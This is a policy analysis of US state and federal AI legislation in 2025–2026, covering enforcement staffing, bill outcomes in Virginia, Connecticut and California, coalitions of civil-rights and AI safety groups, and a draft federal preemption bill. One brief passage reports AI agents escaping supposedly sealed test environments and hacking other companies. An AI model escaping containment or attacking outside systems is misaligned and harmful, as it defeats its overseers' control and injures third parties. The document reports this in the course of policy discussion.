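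Zhang and colleagues focus more on preventing AI disasters than on responding to them, and compare prevention to fire-resistant building codes and response to fire escapes. State offices will need technical staff for prevention too, because a lawyer can mistake a framework with weak safeguards for a thorough one.

### How consumer cases could crowd out frontier work

Consumer laws could even make frontier oversight worse by taking up the same office's time. ASSET is already responsible for scams, privacy, cybersecurity, chatbots and fake intimate images. Another New York law, on unsafe chatbot features for children, takes effect in June 2027, five months after the RAISE Act. Victims of these problems complain, and elected attorneys general have good reasons to help them, but catastrophic risk produces few complaints before the harm occurs. An office that sets its priorities by counting complaints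 would therefore put frontier work last while still appearing efficient.

New York City's consumer department blamed limited resources for its dependence on complaints, then decided that the small number of complaints gave it no reason to look further. Staff shortages are common in state governments too. In a November 2026 survey reported by StateScoop, 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. The survey came from an association of state chief information officers, who mostly manage government's own use of technology, so it offers little direct evidence about enforcement. But the results do suggest that attorneys general will have trouble borrowing experts from elsewhere in state government.

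Some early signals of trouble do not depend on consumers. James's office promoted a whistleblower portal for technology workers in September 2026. Other companies may also notice trouble. Spangler describes several incidents that year in which AI agents escaped supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies, leaving identifiable victims outside the laboratory.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the hack involving OpenAI, so even experienced investigators would have had no violation of that law to pursue.

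Overload is a greater danger in a shared unit than in a separate office like DIGIT, which has no scam victims waiting for help and gets its own funding from the assessments. A state that wants consumer and frontier enforcement to help each other could keep the lawyers together, as ASSET does, while reserving some technical staff for frontier work. New York's division between ASSET and DIGIT comes close to this, but both were too new in December 2026 for anyone to know whether it would work.

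### Whether outside auditors can supply the expertise

States short of technical skill can require developers to hire outside experts. Bommasani and colleagues recommended third-party evaluation of frontier models and argued that existing regulators could act on some of the risks that incident reports reveal, without new AI-specific powers. On this view, a state needs a few people who can commission, read and question technical work, while specialists do the testing. Illinois's required audits and California's voluntary ones both follow this approach. Moses gives 1 May 2027 as the deadline for California's auditor standards, eight months before the date in the statute, presumably because Newsom's September order told agencies to move faster.

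But Local Law 144 also required third-party audits, and its failures are the best available evidence on this proposal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules specified which ratios to calculate but left the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The Comptroller's staff questioned the independence of some auditors and the methods behind some audits. The city department had accepted nearly all of these audits and, even with the outside experts' work available to it, could not tell when that work was poor.

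The newer laws correct some of these faults. Illinois has rules on auditors' access and independence, and California will decide in advance which auditors are qualified, which New York City never did. But developers will still choose and pay their auditors, and there are so few large developers that an auditor that loses one client may lose much of its business. A state would need enough expertise of its own to reject a bad audit from a respected firm. The Comptroller's review suggests a cheap way to test that expertise, which is to have a second team redo a sample of the accepted audits every year and count what the first team missed.

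## The Virginia, Connecticut and California sessions of 2025 and 2026

Consumer and frontier laws can compete for enforcement staff, and before enactment the bills may also compete for legislative time and governors' goodwill. If this political-capital argument is right, frontier bills should do worst in the sessions where consumer bills do best.

| Session | Main consumer bills | Main frontier and verification bills |
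|---|---|---|
| Virginia 2025 | HB 2094 (discrimination): vetoed | No major bill |
| Virginia 2026 | Most AI bills tabled | SB 384 (auditor licensing): cut to a study, then signed |
| Connecticut 2025 | SB 2 (broad AI bill): passed the Senate, then failed | No major bill |
| Connecticut 2026 | SB 5 (chatbots, hiring and more): signed | Whistleblower section of SB 5: signed |
| California 2025 | SB 243 (chatbots): signed; SB 7 (workplace) and AB 1064 (chatbots): vetoed; AB 1018 (automated decisions): delayed | SB 53: signed |
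| California 2026 | SB 947 (workplace) and SB 1119 (chatbots): signed; AB 1018: no final Senate vote recorded | SB 813 and AB 1405 (auditors): signed |

The auditor bills in the right-hand column are only partly about frontier AI, because an independent verification organization could check a hiring program as well as a frontier model.

### Virginia's veto and its study

In March 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed HB 2094, which followed Colorado's approach to high-risk AI. The legislature did not override the veto, according to the legal reference site Ungovr. In the 2026 session, legislators tabled most AI bills. They also let a 2025 law on synthetic digital content lapse by not holding the second vote it needed.

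Virginia passed SB 384 in a weaker form. Early versions would have licensed independent verification organizations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. On 4 February 2026 the Senate finance committee proposed a substitute that only ordered a study. Both chambers passed the study bill, by 84 to 14 and 40 to 0, according to Fathom (2026), a group that promotes these organizations. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it in April.

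The Virginia General Assembly's final text, *Chapter 426*, gave a joint commission until 1 November 2026 to report on matters such as the cost of a verification system and whether licensing was feasible. The law imposes no duty on any AI company, although WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists Virginia among states "imposing" an auditing framework.

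Virginia offers little support for the political-capital argument. No consumer bill replaced SB 384, and the vetoed discrimination bill had failed a year earlier under a different governor. Cost more likely explains the change, because a finance committee made it and told the commission to examine the expense. This is a guess, but the 2025 veto could still have made legislators wary of any binding AI rules.

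### Connecticut's combined law

Connecticut legislators spent several years debating how to regulate AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, a broad bill, SB 2, passed the Senate in 2025 but failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it because he feared it would hamper innovation.

SB 5, which Senator James Maroney led in 2026, dropped the single framework for high-risk AI in favour of separate rules on companion chatbots, hiring software, social media and the labelling of AI-generated content. It passed the House 131 to 17 and the Senate 32 to 4, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026), and Lamont signed it in late May.

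SB 5 requires employers to tell applicants and workers about software that materially influences decisions about them, but they do not have to audit it or assess its risks. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it does not address "algorithmic discrimination", the term that caused much trouble in Colorado. However, under SB 5, using such software is no defense to an ordinary discrimination claim.

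SB 5 has also protected whistleblowers at frontier developers since October 2026, much as California's law does. By January 2027 large developers must let employees report catastrophic risks anonymously and must share the reports with company directors every quarter. The law uses the same thresholds as California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). It does not require a frontier framework or incident reports, but its whistleblower protections go beyond New York's frontier law, which has none.

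This is good evidence against the political-capital argument. A frontier provision became law as part of a popular consumer bill, without needing its own vote or signature. The drafters could also take their definitions from states that had already passed frontier laws. Legislators voted on all 39 sections together, though, so the vote is weak evidence of support for the frontier section. Legislators might have passed a stronger frontier law if they had not spent years on broad consumer bills, but it is not clear that any of them had one ready.

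### California in 2025

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and vetoed SB 7 two weeks later. SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act", would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Newsom said he shared McNerney's concerns but found the rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

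The veto was a clear win for the California Chamber of Commerce. The chamber had labelled 29 bills "cost drivers", and its *Legislative Year Ends with Strong Finish for Business* (2025) reports that only SB 7 passed the legislature with its most objectionable provisions intact.

AB 1018, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, never reached Newsom. It covered automated decisions about jobs, housing, school admissions and other important matters. It would have required developers to check their systems for bias, and would have let people correct and appeal decisions. A large service workers' union and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored it, and the Assembly passed it 50 to 16, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025).

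CalMatters (2025) reported that, in the final hours of the session, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026 to allow more talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to the technology industry's concerns.

FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, records that the Senate moved AB 1018 to its inactive file at the request of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Bauer-Kahan had announced the delay the day before, so Wiener was probably carrying out her decision in the Senate rather than trading AB 1018 for SB 53. He had also voted for AB 1018 in committee that July.

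On the day he vetoed SB 7, Newsom also vetoed Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, which would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots, and signed the narrower SB 243. Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots* describes weeks of lobbying beforehand. According to Newsday, the industry had argued that AB 1064 was broad enough to take away useful products such as AI tutors.

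### California in 2026

McNerney brought the workplace bill back as SB 947, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Like SB 7, it bars employers from disciplining or firing someone based solely on an automated system's output. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the worker can ask what data the system used. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found no other state with a ban on relying solely on software for these decisions.

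The California Chamber of Commerce still complained of "overly broad definitions", much the same fault Newsom had found in SB 7. The politics had changed as well as the text. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had warned Newsom that their support for any presidential campaign would depend partly on nine AI bills. He signed seven and vetoed two on health care.

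These consumer laws did not stop Newsom from signing bills on AI safety. Three weeks before SB 947, he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the laws on independent auditors. McNerney wrote both SB 947 and SB 813, so one senator got a workplace law and a safety law through the same session. On the same day as SB 947, Newsom signed a law that makes gene synthesis companies verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). That law addresses biological weapons, a danger that frontier safety laws also address, though it is not a frontier safety law itself.

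The chatbot law SB 1119 may help frontier auditing. It requires operators to have independent auditors check their compliance with its child-safety rules. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that AB 1405 requires auditors to register by 2029 if they assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Chatbot companies would therefore give registered auditors paid work, whereas California doesn't yet require frontier developers to hire auditors. It is much less certain whether firms that check child-safety settings will learn to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

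AB 1018 did worse, even after Bauer-Kahan weakened it. The Senate revived the bill on 21 August, ten days before the session ended. The new version dropped the impact assessments and third-party audits, and applied several duties only when a decision went against someone. The Orange County Business Council called the changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill, partly because it would add to a patchwork of obligations (*Automated decision systems legislation reactivated*, 2026).

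On 30 August, AB 1018 was one step from a final Senate vote. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) had recorded no such vote by 1 September, the day after the session ended. The bill almost certainly died, because 2026 was the second year of a two-year session (Alajaji, 2026, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*) and Bauer-Kahan could not hold it over again.

### Three explanations for the outcomes

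Newsom acted on 917 bills in 2025, so AI bills are not competing for a scarce supply of signatures. His willingness to confront the technology industry might be limited, but in 2026 he signed more of the AI bills that unions wanted and also two laws on AI auditing, the opposite of what we would expect if that limit were fixed.

Signing AI laws can also add to a governor's political capital. By September 2026 Newsom was contrasting California's AI rules with the White House's inaction, and Johnson thought the labor laws might improve Newsom's chances in an expected presidential campaign. A governor who gains support by signing one AI law has more reason to sign the next. That may not apply to a governor with no presidential ambitions, or to one whose voters care less about AI.

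Legislative time is a more plausible constraint, since AB 1018 ran out of it twice. But AB 1018 was a consumer bill, and work on a frontier bill does not appear to have caused its failure. Bauer-Kahan said the first delay was needed to negotiate with Newsom and the bill's opponents.

A governor might sign a consumer AI bill to offset vetoing a frontier AI bill, or the reverse. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier bill, but signed the AI Transparency Act, a consumer bill. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a frontier bill, and then vetoed SB 7, a consumer bill. If he vetoed SB 7 to reassure businesses after signing SB 53, consumer bills helped frontier governance by giving him a bill to veto.

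Reports of the veto messages don't support this explanation. Newsom objected that SB 7 was too broad. He had objected to SB 1047 because it set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Governors rarely admit to political trades in a veto message, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence against one. But the clearest case of balancing was the pair of chatbot decisions in October 2025, and both of those were on consumer bills. In 2026 Newsom signed major consumer and frontier bills, with no veto of a frontier bill to offset.

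**Industry lobbying** is the explanation that best fits the outcomes, if it includes lobbying by unions. A discrimination bill like AB 1018 covers employers, landlords, lenders and schools as well as software companies, which helps explain why it had more than 70 opponents. OCBC represents many businesses that a frontier law would not cover.

Frontier bills affect far fewer companies, and those companies often disagree. The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813 and AB 1405, while OpenAI and Anthropic supported both, according to MLex (2026). Lobbying also changed the content of frontier bills. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 became law only after the technology industry had weakened it.

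The California Chamber of Commerce fought both SB 7, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 947, which he signed, so business opposition alone cannot explain the different outcomes. The unions' campaign probably changed Newsom's mind, although the revised text may have made that easier.

A bill's breadth also affected its chances of passing, for both kinds of bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the lighter SB 53. Lamont threatened to veto SB 2 but accepted SB 5, and Virginia's legislators passed a study instead of a licensing system. In each case, the sponsors got something passed by asking for less. AB 1018, however, failed even after Bauer-Kahan had dropped its audits.

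### Why the failed discrimination bills do not settle the matter

Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that broad bills against algorithmic discrimination "failed in every state in 2025". California and New York enacted frontier safety laws that year. Legislators may have had only enough political capital for one kind of AI law and chosen the frontier kind, or frontier bills may have succeeded because the discrimination bills had failed.

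But discrimination bills are only one kind of consumer bill, and other kinds passed in 2025, including California's SB 243. Ball's count also concerns broad bills like Colorado's. Texas passed a narrower statute in 2025, and in 2026 California enacted a law requiring developers of clinical decision tools to take reasonable steps against bias. Legislators were still willing to protect consumers, but they had turned against the broad Colorado design, which was expensive and unpopular.

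Two frontier laws are too few to establish a pattern, especially since both came from large Democratic states with an unusual interest in technology. Legislators in Washington, New York and New Mexico introduced discrimination bills again in January 2026. The New York bill did not stop the state from finishing its amendments to the RAISE Act, its frontier law, that winter.

The competition may still be stronger than the sessions of 2025 and 2026 suggest, because the frontier laws that passed required so little of developers. Newsom needed far less political capital to sign SB 53 than he would have needed to sign SB 1047. Political capital would matter more for a law with mandatory outside verification or emergency shutdown powers, which Newsom told his agencies to study in September 2026. The 2026 legislative session was his last scheduled one, so his successor will probably have to decide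 whether to sign such a law, possibly in the same year as another version of AB 1018.

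## Civil-rights and AI safety groups on the same bills

California's committee records suggest that civil-rights and AI safety groups mostly did not oppose each other's bills. In 2025, no AI safety group registered opposition to AB 1018, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's discrimination bill, and no civil-rights group registered opposition to SB 53, the frontier AI law. But few organizations supported both bills, and most that did were unions or groups that want to limit the power of technology companies.

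### What the two groups want

AI safety groups want governments to act before a disaster happens. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, co-sponsored SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It told legislators about a 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", according to an April 2024 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Another co-sponsor, Encode Justice, asked for rigorous testing before release, protection against hackers and monitoring afterwards.

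Civil-rights groups argue from harm that has already happened. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) recorded that supporters of AB 1018's bias tests and rights of appeal cited lenders whose software was twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white ones with the same finances, and health software that underestimated the needs of Black patients. In a letter published by EPIC (2025), supporters called generative AI only "a new piece of the puzzle" because automated decisions had affected their communities for years.

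The two bills also had different kinds of supporters. The 39 supporters of SB 1047 in June 2024 included safety research organizations such as Redwood Research, student groups at Harvard and MIT, and many technology startups. The 57 supporters of AB 1018 were mainly unions, legal aid offices, and organizations working on housing, immigration, privacy, or racial justice.

AI safety groups, civil-rights groups and unions also get their money from different sources, so a gain for one need not come out of another's budget. The Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research have both received large grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Unions pay for their lobbying mostly from members' dues, and civil-rights groups rely heavily on other foundations and donors.

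### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

The two groups had earlier disagreed over whether to focus on AI's present harms or on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes their claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

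A more careful version of the argument is about institutions. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. For example, a government might set up an office to study runaway AI while leaving its civil-rights agency understaffed.

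*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps, one of which is that talk of catastrophe has increased hype about AI and investment in it. Investment did rise, but a simpler explanation is that the release of ChatGPT attracted the money and also made more people worry about where AI was heading. Even if the talk brought in money, that would not show that anyone paid less attention to biased software.

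Public opinion is easier to test than institutions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to the Zurich research network DIZH. The researchers recorded their plans in advance (preregistration), which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits.

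The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risk but no less concerned about present harm. Respondents were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

This is strong evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias. It is much weaker evidence about lobbying, because a survey respondent can worry about two things at once, while an advocacy group with one lobbyist has to choose which hearing to attend. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, written from the safety side, concludes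 that such claims of distraction should generally be assumed false, which is more than the experiments show.

The experiments also tested whether fear of catastrophe displaces concern about present harm. For frontier laws the danger is mostly the opposite, that legislators will deal with the harms voters already care about and never get to the catastrophic ones. Safety groups can respond by campaigning on present harms themselves. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and the results supported talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Some of the researchers work for campaigning organizations, so they have a professional interest in the question, but their advice resembles what supporters of New York's frontier law did.

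### Who registered for both kinds of bill in California

California's committee analyses list the organizations that have registered a position on a bill. The table compares the two frontier bills with AB 1018 and AB 2930, Bauer-Kahan's similar 2024 bill.

| Frontier bill | Discrimination bill | Supporters of the frontier bill who also supported the other | Opponents of the frontier bill who also opposed the other |
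|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | AB 2930, July 2024 | 1 of 39 | 2 of 21 |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | AB 1018, July 2025 | 2 of 39 | 14 of 21 |
| SB 53, September 2025 | AB 1018, July 2025 | 7 of 54 | 8 of 9 |

These counts treat state and national branches of one organization as the same group, and Encode's three entries on the SB 53 list as one. Opponents include groups that would have dropped their opposition if the author had amended the bill. The SB 1047 list dates from three months before the veto, so it leaves out anyone who joined later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) warned that some groups might not have updated their positions on SB 53.

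The seven organizations that supported both SB 53 and AB 1018 were:

- SEIU California, the service workers' union
- the California Federation of Labor Unions
- TechEquity Action
- Economic Security California Action
- Tech Oversight
- Common Sense Media, which works on children and media
- Oakland Privacy

SEIU California and TechEquity Action sponsored AB 1018. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 53 and is the only organization that supported all four bills. SEIU California also supported SB 1047, while Oakland Privacy would support that bill only if it was amended.

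No dedicated AI safety group supported AB 1018. The Greenlining Institute, Equal Rights Advocates, the San Francisco Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights, EPIC and Consumer Reports supported AB 1018 but not SB 53. Registering support takes little more than a letter, so these absences suggest that neither side gave the other's bill much priority. They need not mean hostility, since small organizations usually stay within their own field.

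The University of California is the only organization that supported one of the 2025 bills, SB 53, and opposed the other, AB 1018. SB 53 proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to be based at the university if possible. AB 1018 would have regulated automated decisions about education, jobs and health care, and the university makes all three kinds. Its positions fit its own interests better than they fit any view about which AI risks matter more.

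Industry was far more united in 2025. Eight of SB 53's nine opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed AB 1018, the discrimination bill. In 2024 the opponents of the two types of bill had barely overlapped, because banks, insurers and hospitals led the opposition to AB 2930, while technology and general business associations fought SB 1047. By 2025 those associations also opposed the discrimination bill, so its supporters and the safety groups had a common opponent.

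The sharpest split in these records is among groups on the civil-rights side. In April 2024, worker, consumer and civil-rights organizations said in a letter published by Consumer Reports (2024) that they would support AB 2930 only if Bauer-Kahan amended it. Two civil-liberties groups, ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, still opposed the bill in July, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had, however, been willing to support SB 1047 with amendments.

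### Why the shared supporters joined SB 53

Besides protection from catastrophe, SB 53 offered its supporters CalCompute, which would give researchers and startups access to computing power that only a few companies can afford. When safety and other groups wrote to legislators in August 2025, they described CalCompute before the safety requirements (Encode, 2025).

Economic Security California Action was mainly interested in access to computing power. In 2024 it supported SB 1047, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and large models. Its press release *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) again put access to computing power ahead of safety. SB 53 would give labor organizations three of the 14 seats on the body planning CalCompute, and another three to ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. Unions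 probably also liked the bill's whistleblower protections.

The coalition for SB 53 was partly a bargain among groups with different aims, each of which got something in the bill. Such a bargain can pass a law, but the partners may not defend the parts they care least about. If Congress preempted SB 53's safety rules but left CalCompute alone, Economic Security California Action would keep much of what it wanted.

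Legislators worked together too. Bauer-Kahan chaired the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action testified together at the hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript. In July 2025 the committee strengthened the bill, by its own account, and approved it 10–0.

At the end of that session, on 12 September, Bauer-Kahan announced that she was pausing AB 1018. A day later, Economic Security California Action celebrated the Assembly's passage of SB 53. These different outcomes could have divided the two groups. But in the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), Samantha Gordon, chief advocacy officer of TechEquity, which supported both bills, blamed "massive industry opposition" rather than the safety groups.

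Both groups had also pushed for independent audits and lost. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group, had argued over SB 1047 that technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". AB 1018's supporters wanted an independent third party to verify the tests for bias. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected that auditors would form a monopoly and then a "costly cottage industry". Bauer-Kahan agreed to delay AB 1018's audits for developers until 2030 and to drop those for deployers. SB 53 lost an audit requirement that would have started in 2030.

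Civil-rights and AI safety groups faced many of the same opponents on audits and could have campaigned for them together, but they do not appear to have done so in 2025. One difficulty is that they need different auditors, because someone who can measure bias in a hiring program may know nothing about biological weapons.

### The RAISE Act and New York's discrimination bill

New York's legislature lists a bill's sponsors but not its registered supporters, so the comparison there depends on letters, articles and testimony. Much of the public support for the RAISE Act, the state's frontier law, came from people concerned about present harm. In a December 2025 letter published by Tech Oversight (2025), parents, including some who had lost children to "the harms of AI chatbots and social media", urged Governor Hochul to sign it.

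Unions and artists also supported the RAISE Act. The bill's Assembly sponsor and the president of the Public Employees Federation, a union of state workers, wrote *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025), which presented the bill as part of a public employee's basic duty to keep people safe. In *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025), Dance/NYC told the arts community that the bill would help lead to protections for cultural workers.

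The RAISE Act does little directly for any of these supporters, since it does not cover companion chatbots or artists' jobs. Some may have seen it as a first step, and others may have thought it did more than it does. Anger about consumer harms still helped a frontier law, as consumer issues were supposed to do. Supporters who expected the law to protect their children or their jobs could lose interest once they see what it covers.

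New York's main discrimination bill, the New York AI Act, had different advocates. EPIC's Kara Williams testified for it in January 2026, four weeks after Hochul signed the RAISE Act (EPIC 2026). In its own testimony, the New York Civil Liberties Union offered legislators two bills on digital fairness and workplace surveillance and a state insurance letter as models, none of which is about frontier safety (NYCLU).

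No organization clearly campaigned for both bills, though the record is much thinner than California's. One legislator, Senator Andrew Gounardes, backed both. He sponsored the RAISE Act with Bores, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), and the New York State Assembly lists him as one of 16 co-sponsors of the discrimination bill, the New York AI Act. That bill was still before a Senate committee in May 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169*.

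Opponents of the two bills used different arguments. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* said the RAISE Act would obstruct innovation and impose unworkable burdens on developers. Business groups attacked the discrimination bill mainly for exposing ordinary companies to lawsuits.

### Where their demands could conflict

The New York AI Act would let individuals sue companies and would, in some cases, presume the company liable unless it proved otherwise. Business Council of New York State's *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)* predicted that this would cause a "litigation frenzy". Civil-rights groups have good reason to want private lawsuits, since New York City's hiring law showed how little an agency may do with its powers. Safety groups lose less without them because their aim is prevention. A legislature could therefore offer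 a law without private lawsuits that safety groups might accept but civil-rights groups would find too weak.

This conflict has not arisen in California. AB 1018 left enforcement to public officials, as did SB 53 for its safety duties. Even the Chamber of Commerce's coalition said it appreciated "the absence of a private right of action" in AB 1018.

A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, even when nobody intended it to. AB 1018 would have made developers evaluate whether their systems were likely to have one. Google had objected to AB 2930's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covered "unjustified" differences in treatment or impact, and wanted it limited to unlawful ones. It argued that the state would otherwise hold software to a stricter standard than human decision-makers.

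Safety groups have no obvious stake in how a statute defines discrimination, but they may have a tactical reason to avoid the subject. A safety group that needs Republican votes would not want its own bill to attract the kind of attack the Justice Department made on Colorado's law. That could explain why safety groups stayed away from AB 1018, but none gave this reason in the committee records.

Exemptions for small companies undermine civil-rights groups' goals more than AI safety groups' goals. A startup's hiring program can reject applicants as unfairly as Google's, and AB 1018 set no minimum revenue for developers. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a safety law can exempt most companies and still cover the leading ones. During SB 53's passage, legislators raised the revenue threshold for its heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic praised the exemptions,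 saying that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models.

Safety groups may also come to want broader coverage as the cost of training a given level of capability falls. The Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations argued that SB 53 would miss small developers of dangerous models, and gave China's DeepSeek as an example. They had an interest in weakening the bill, but Newsom's expert group had made the same point.

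The most serious conflict would come from a federal bill that gave one group strong rules and preempted state laws that the other supports. In supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that frontier safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations". SB 53 regulates Anthropic, so the company's view does not represent that of the safety groups, but many safety advocates could reasonably accept preemption in exchange for a federal law stricter than SB 53.

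Civil-rights groups have also been willing to accept limits on state authority in exchange for federal protections, as their support for the 2022 federal privacy bill showed. Both they and AI safety groups opposed the 2025 moratorium, which offered them nothing in return. The two are most likely to stay allied against a bill that preempts both kinds of state law without replacing either.

Civil-rights and AI safety groups do not appear to have publicly disagreed over a state bill in 2026, or to have campaigned together for both consumer and frontier bills. AB 1018 failed for good that August, as the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* confirms. This left civil-rights groups without the broad California law they had sought since at least 2024, while safety groups had SB 53 to protect. California's civil-rights groups would now lose very little if a federal bill preempted only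 frontier laws.

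## The Great American AI Act and the division of development from use

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal bill that would override the state frontier laws and leave most state consumer laws in place. The bill would set national safety rules for frontier developers. In return, it would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still regulate how anyone uses them.

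The 2025 moratorium had treated nearly all state AI laws alike. Obernolte and Trahan had to decide how to treat each kind, and members of Congress revised that decision several times before the end of the year. Those revisions are the best available evidence on whether consumer laws make a federal safety law harder to pass.

### What the June draft offered and what it took

Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a frontier framework and report critical safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could receive the reports and go to court alongside the federal government. Much of this came from California's SB 53, and Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, found provisions that the drafters had copied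 from it almost word for word (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

The draft also went further than the states had. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, would get $100 million a year, up from about $15 million, and would license independent verification organizations. These auditors would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors will check only whether the developer obeyed the law and its own plan. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for frameworks. To show why that matters, Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework. California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

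Bullock found two serious gaps in the draft. It protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, so an employee who reported a grave but legal danger could still lose their job. It also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate.

In exchange, the draft bill would ban state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States would keep generally applicable laws, ordinary lawsuits such as product liability claims, and laws on anything that happens once a model is deployed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the main state laws affected. The federal standard would displace the three frontier laws. California would also lose AB 2013, its training-data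 law, and part of SB 942, which makes large AI companies watermark the images, audio and video their products generate.

The federal rules that replaced state law applied only to frontier developers, but the ban protected anyone who trained a model of any size. A startup would therefore face no state or federal AI rules on how it trained a small model. Trahan's office presented this as a benefit, because AB 2013 burdens startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies.

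Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, defended the draft as an alternative to "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*). But most state AI laws concern use, and the draft would have left those in place. The frontier laws it would have displaced came from three states and were nearly identical. Houchin was using the variety of consumer laws to justify overriding frontier laws, as people who consider consumer laws a hindrance would predict.

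The sponsors also had reasons other than the patchwork. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, moved her to support the bill. On 12 June the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public altogether. Bullock thought this improvised decision, which had nothing to do with chatbots or hiring software, showed how urgently the country needed a proper federal law.

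### Two other bargains

Dean Ball's proposal was nearly the reverse of the Obernolte-Trahan trade. It would also pair federal transparency rules with three years of preemption, but the states would mostly give up consumer laws, including those on discrimination and disclosure. It would preempt Colorado's replacement law and many chatbot laws.

The two plans give relief to different companies. Under Ball's plan, frontier developers would accept stricter rules, while much of the relief would go to employers, landlords and insurers. Under Obernolte and Trahan's plan, the companies that take on the federal duties would also be freed from the state frontier laws. The second plan is easier to negotiate because each company can weigh what it gains against what it loses, but it gives industry less because the three state frontier laws require little of developers.

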